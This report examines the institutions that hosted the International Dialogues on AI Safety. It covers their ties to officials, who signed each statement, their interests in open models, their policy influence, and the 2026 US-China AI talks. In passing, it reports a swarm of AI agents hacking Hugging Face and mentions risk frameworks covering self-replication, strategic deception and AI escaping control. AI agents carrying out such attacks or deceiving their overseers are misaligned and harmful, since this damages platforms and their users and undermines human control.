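| Meeting with Long Teng, vice-minister of science and technology | Between the 26th and 28th | Separate meeting during the conference | Hinton; other ministry officials |

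The meeting with Chen is the hardest to attribute to a host institution. Chen sits on the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, so securing a meeting with him would be impressive for any host. Yao, who heads a host institution, attended, but so did Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, neither of whom signed the dialogue's statement. Their presence fits the city's description of the meeting as a reception for conference guests. Yao may well have helped to arrange it, though if he did, his own reputation probably mattered more than his institute's.

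The Shanghai AI Laboratory had a large part in the conference itself. It organised the plenary session on science with the local district government and an academic alliance, and a vice-minister and a vice-mayor spoke there. The Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) shows Hinton and Zhou talking at the session. The session is good evidence that the laboratory can get senior officials to attend an event, but not that it did so for the dialogue.

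The list of signatories is firmer evidence of access. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The academy evaluates AI models and coordinates Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. Though not ministers, the two were well placed to turn a general recommendation into a test that a company would have to take seriously. It is again unknown whether a host invited them.

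### Hosts with models of their own

Unlike the European hosts, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory build the sort of system that the scientists wanted to restrict. For example, the Beijing statement called for governments to register large training runs, and developers have an interest in how "large" is defined. About two weeks after the Beijing meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a technical report on InternLM2, a language model that anyone could download. According to Concordia AI, the laboratory's researchers seemed to have tested the aligned version mainly for performance and not for safety.

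The hosts also have an interest in prestige. Singer and colleagues describe several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that appeared to be competing in late 2024 to become China's official AI safety institute. Famous foreign guests help in that kind of contest. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, while its priority at home remained economic growth. A government with those aims benefits from a dialogue in Shanghai even if nobody acts on the resulting statement.

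There is little sign that BAAI used its position to weaken the Beijing text. The statement called for more than a third of AI research spending to go to safety, while HongJiang Zhang publicly supported a minimum of 10 or 15% that same month. If BAAI had controlled the drafting, the figure would probably have been closer to his. But the scientists had already settled on a third at Ditchley, and lowering that figure would have been embarrassing.

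It is harder to judge what the hosts may have kept out. Zhang favours open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory releases them. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Neither the five red lines from Beijing nor the three main recommendations from Shanghai deal directly with open models. The hosts' interests could explain the omission, but so could the need for consensus, because scientists outside China also disagree about open models.

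The best reply to these worries is that a statement about frontier AI has to reach the people who build it. MERICS argues that state-backed laboratories are among the leaders in developing advanced AI in China, whereas large technology companies dominate in the United States. On this view, a Chinese host that built no models would have less at stake in the text, but persuading it would matter much less. IAPS recommended both BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners for foreign AI safety institutes.

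The Shanghai AI Laboratory's later work gives this reply some support. During the World AI Conference, it released a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and a report on tests of 18 leading models against that framework. The framework sets warning levels and red lines for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-replication and strategic deception. These overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the work must have begun well before the Shanghai dialogue, and many others were proposing similar limits, so the dialogues deserve at most part of the credit.

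Outreach to companies has had less effect so far. Zhipu AI and 01.AI, whose leaders came to the Beijing dialogue, later signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, international promises first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

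The case for state-backed hosts has also weakened since MERICS made it around the end of 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, released its R1 model and showed that it could compete with the best American developers. Its founder soon met Xi and Li Qiang. For a dialogue meant to influence Chinese AI, a host's introductions to companies like DeepSeek may now matter more than the host's own models. Nobody from DeepSeek signed the statement in Shanghai, however.

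## How far the hosts lent the statements authority

The signatory lists are the best evidence of what a host added to a statement, because they show whether the host's leaders signed it and whether the meeting attracted people who had not signed earlier statements.

### Who signed, and where

The table counts the signatories from each host institution, using the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

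| Institution | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Foundation | 0 (host) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CHAI | 1 (host) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BAAI | 1 | 3 (host) | 2 | 0 |
| Berggruen Institute | 0 | 0 | 1 (host) | 0 |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 (host) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (host) |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

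The Qi Zhi Institute's figures all include Yao, although CHAI's 2023 press release listed only his posts at Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The Venice total may be 32, since *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory there. London is missing because the account from Tsinghua IIIS lists only the four conveners as signatories.

Few signatories of any statement came from the host institutions. Three of the 24 in Beijing were from BAAI, and five of the 32 in Shanghai were from the two hosts there. In Venice, one signatory was from the host, the Berggruen Institute, and four were from the organiser, SAIF.

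Hosting did not bring in many new signatories from the host institutions either. Three of the five signatories from the Shanghai hosts had already signed in Venice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had two signatories at both meetings. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is not on the Shanghai list, although IDAIS describes him as a prominent attendee. He may have had a reason for not signing that was unrelated to the text, but the signatures do not show that the laboratory's leadership endorsed the statement.

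Even a director's signature commits only the director. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao and Zeng Yi also signed, carries a note that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". Affiliations on the IDAIS statements don't imply it either, though some readers will surely infer it anyway.

The country where a meeting took place seems to have mattered more than the host's own staff. Nine of the 13 new signatories in Beijing worked in China, as did eight of the 11 in Shanghai, but only four of the 15 in Venice. Some Chinese organisations have had staff sign only in China: ByteDance in Beijing, the AI developer StepFun in Shanghai, and RealAI in both cities. The same is true of one state body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Zhipu AI's chief scientist, however, signed in Venice.

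None of this proves that the hosts caused anyone to sign, because the place, the subject and SAIF's contacts changed between meetings along with the host. Company executives in Beijing may have signed because the presence of officials made signing look safe, whoever the host was. The lists also leave out everyone who declined, and with about 30 names on each, two or three invitations could change the pattern.

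### Hosts from among the signatories

Of the five institutions that hosted after Oxford, all but the Berggruen Institute already had a signatory. HongJiang Zhang signed at Ditchley Park before BAAI became the partner in Beijing. Yao had convened the series, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had signed in Venice. Trager had signed three statements before his Oxford group co-hosted the London meeting.

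Signatories later involved their institutions as hosts, which may show that their commitment grew. That would be encouraging, since hosting takes staff time and risks an institution's reputation, while signing takes little effort. But it may instead show that the dialogues are a closed circle of people who already agree and take turns hosting each other.

The share of repeat signatories rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 16 of 31 in Venice and 21 of 32 in Shanghai, which gives the second reading some support. Some of that rise was bound to happen, because the pool of earlier signatories grows with each meeting. Some people also leave, such as Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements but not the fourth.

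Both readings are probably right, but the second matters more for the statements' authority. If the director of a host institution has already signed three statements, the institution's name gives an outsider little new reason to believe the fourth. An outsider would have more reason to believe it if an institution that had been sceptical of extreme risks agreed to host.

### Citations and influence

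The Financial Times interpreted the officials' presence in Beijing as tacit endorsement, which is the clearest case of a meeting's setting adding authority. Other outlets repeated this interpretation, including the technology site Slashdot, which copied the sentence word for word. All of them relied on one newspaper's judgement, which was about the officials rather than BAAI.

Official bodies have cited the statements too. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the first two in footnotes to its 2025 report on AI governance. It calls the first the "Ditchley Statement", after the country house. The footnote for the second gives the location as Beijing but doesn't mention BAAI.

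AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) among its editors' picks. The entry describes the Venice text as "enacted" on 8 September 2024, although it is not binding. A citation or database entry shows that someone noticed a statement, but showing influence would require evidence that a government did something it would not otherwise have done.

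No Chinese policy document is known to cite an IDAIS statement. Concordia AI reports that the World AI Conference of July 2025 released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals. The conference opened the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so officials must have written most of the plan before the scientists signed their statement. Chinese leaders also hear similar warnings from other people. Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned at the conference that self-improving AI could escape control.

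The dialogues more plausibly had influence through their participants. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), call Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan key "policy entrepreneurs" behind CnAISDA, China's AI safety network. Xue is a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council. All three have signed several IDAIS statements. But Singer and colleagues trace the network back to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI in the late 2010s, years before the Ditchley meeting. The dialogues may have helped these people without prompting their work on AI safety.

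A more recent example is also hard to credit to IDAIS. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Zhou chairs a group connected with China's work on AI standards, and Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, is a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou suggested that countries could recognise each other's evaluations of AI systems. This is close to the Shanghai statement's call for international coordination on standards. However, both men run organisations that evaluate AI models, and they would be obvious choices for such a group even without IDAIS.

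### Money, secrecy and the missing American meeting

Dependence on a donor has damaged this kind of dialogue before. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first Pugwash Conference in 1957 and held it at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. He also campaigned openly for friendlier relations with the Soviet Union, which awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. His politics helped American critics dismiss the conferences as Soviet propaganda, and the scientists who ran them looked for money elsewhere. The damage was not permanent, since Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, as Gardels notes.

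The Berggruen Institute is the IDAIS host most like Eaton, with a rich founder and a house of its own. But no institution has hosted more than once, so one donor or government cannot easily discredit the whole series. However, hostile critics can choose among several hosts. An American can point to BAAI, for example, and a Chinese official to Ditchley.

It would be worse if hosts affected the wording. The main demands from Beijing and Shanghai leave out open models, whereas both statements from Britain address them directly. CHAI's text of the 2023 statement calls for registration of powerful models "including open-source copies and derivatives". The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, calls delays before release particularly important for open models because nobody can recall them.

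The contrast is weak evidence that the Chinese hosts applied pressure. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both British texts, so leading Chinese scientists could accept such language. The London meeting was also about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are hard to discuss without mentioning open models.

Secrecy about who attended is a fairer complaint. Some confidentiality is necessary, but another unofficial dialogue keeps less secret. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of off-the-record talks in Beijing and lists both delegations. Those delegations included former officials, who can be more open than serving ones, but IDAIS could still name its scientists and leave out the officials.

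The lack of a meeting in the United States may be the most serious gap. The organisers have never named a serving American official as someone the scientists met. Visas and suspicion of Chinese institutions are plausible reasons for not meeting there, although Chinese scholars can evidently find an audience in Washington. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes a public meeting on 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London dialogue ended. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the speakers included Xue Lan and Max Tegmark of MIT, both IDAIS signatories.

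The Sanders event reached American politicians more directly than any dialogue had, but it was public and tied to one senator on the left, so his opponents could easily ignore it. A university or think tank with contacts in both parties would be a better host for IDAIS, if one were willing.

### Official talks and unofficial hosts

The first dialogue took place a month before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up government talks on AI. The two governments tried again to set up talks in 2026. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to do so at a summit in Beijing in May. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea then but did not formalise it.

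In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first exchange had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. Days later, both governments announced further exchanges and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They planned the next exchange for November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), dated 11 November, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that a dialogue had begun, but it is unclear whether he meant the November exchange.

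The incident channel is the closest match so far between an IDAIS recommendation and a government decision. Five months earlier, the London statement had called on the leading AI countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats. But neither government's announcement, as quoted, mentions the scientists, and both governments had more immediate reasons to act. In July, as Lim and Kok recount, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

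Official talks make a host's introductions less valuable, because the two governments no longer need scientists to carry messages between them, though they may need more technical help. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, incident classifications and emergency procedures would help early in a crisis. Scientists could work on the classifications, and a host with its own researchers, like the Oxford group, would suit that work better than a country house.

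Another analyst told Lim and Kok that the official plan does not include private companies. Unofficial hosts can sometimes bring them in. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation. Nobody from those companies had signed the 2023 statement from Ditchley Park. King Charles had invited the participants to the meeting that started the negotiations, and his invitation probably helped more than anything Ditchley could offer. LaCasse names no Chinese signatory.

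The talks also make it somewhat safer politically for Americans to participate, since their own government is now discussing the same subject with China. This could make it easier to find an American host. But the talks may make participation riskier for Chinese scientists. The former US officials in Chow's report valued AI safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the report, and may become more careful about what their scientists tell foreigners.

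The official talks could easily break down. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent announced the dialogue, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. If the governments stopped talking, the Oxford or Berggruen groups could keep inviting people, but BAAI and the Shanghai laboratories would probably need at least quiet approval from Beijing to do the same.
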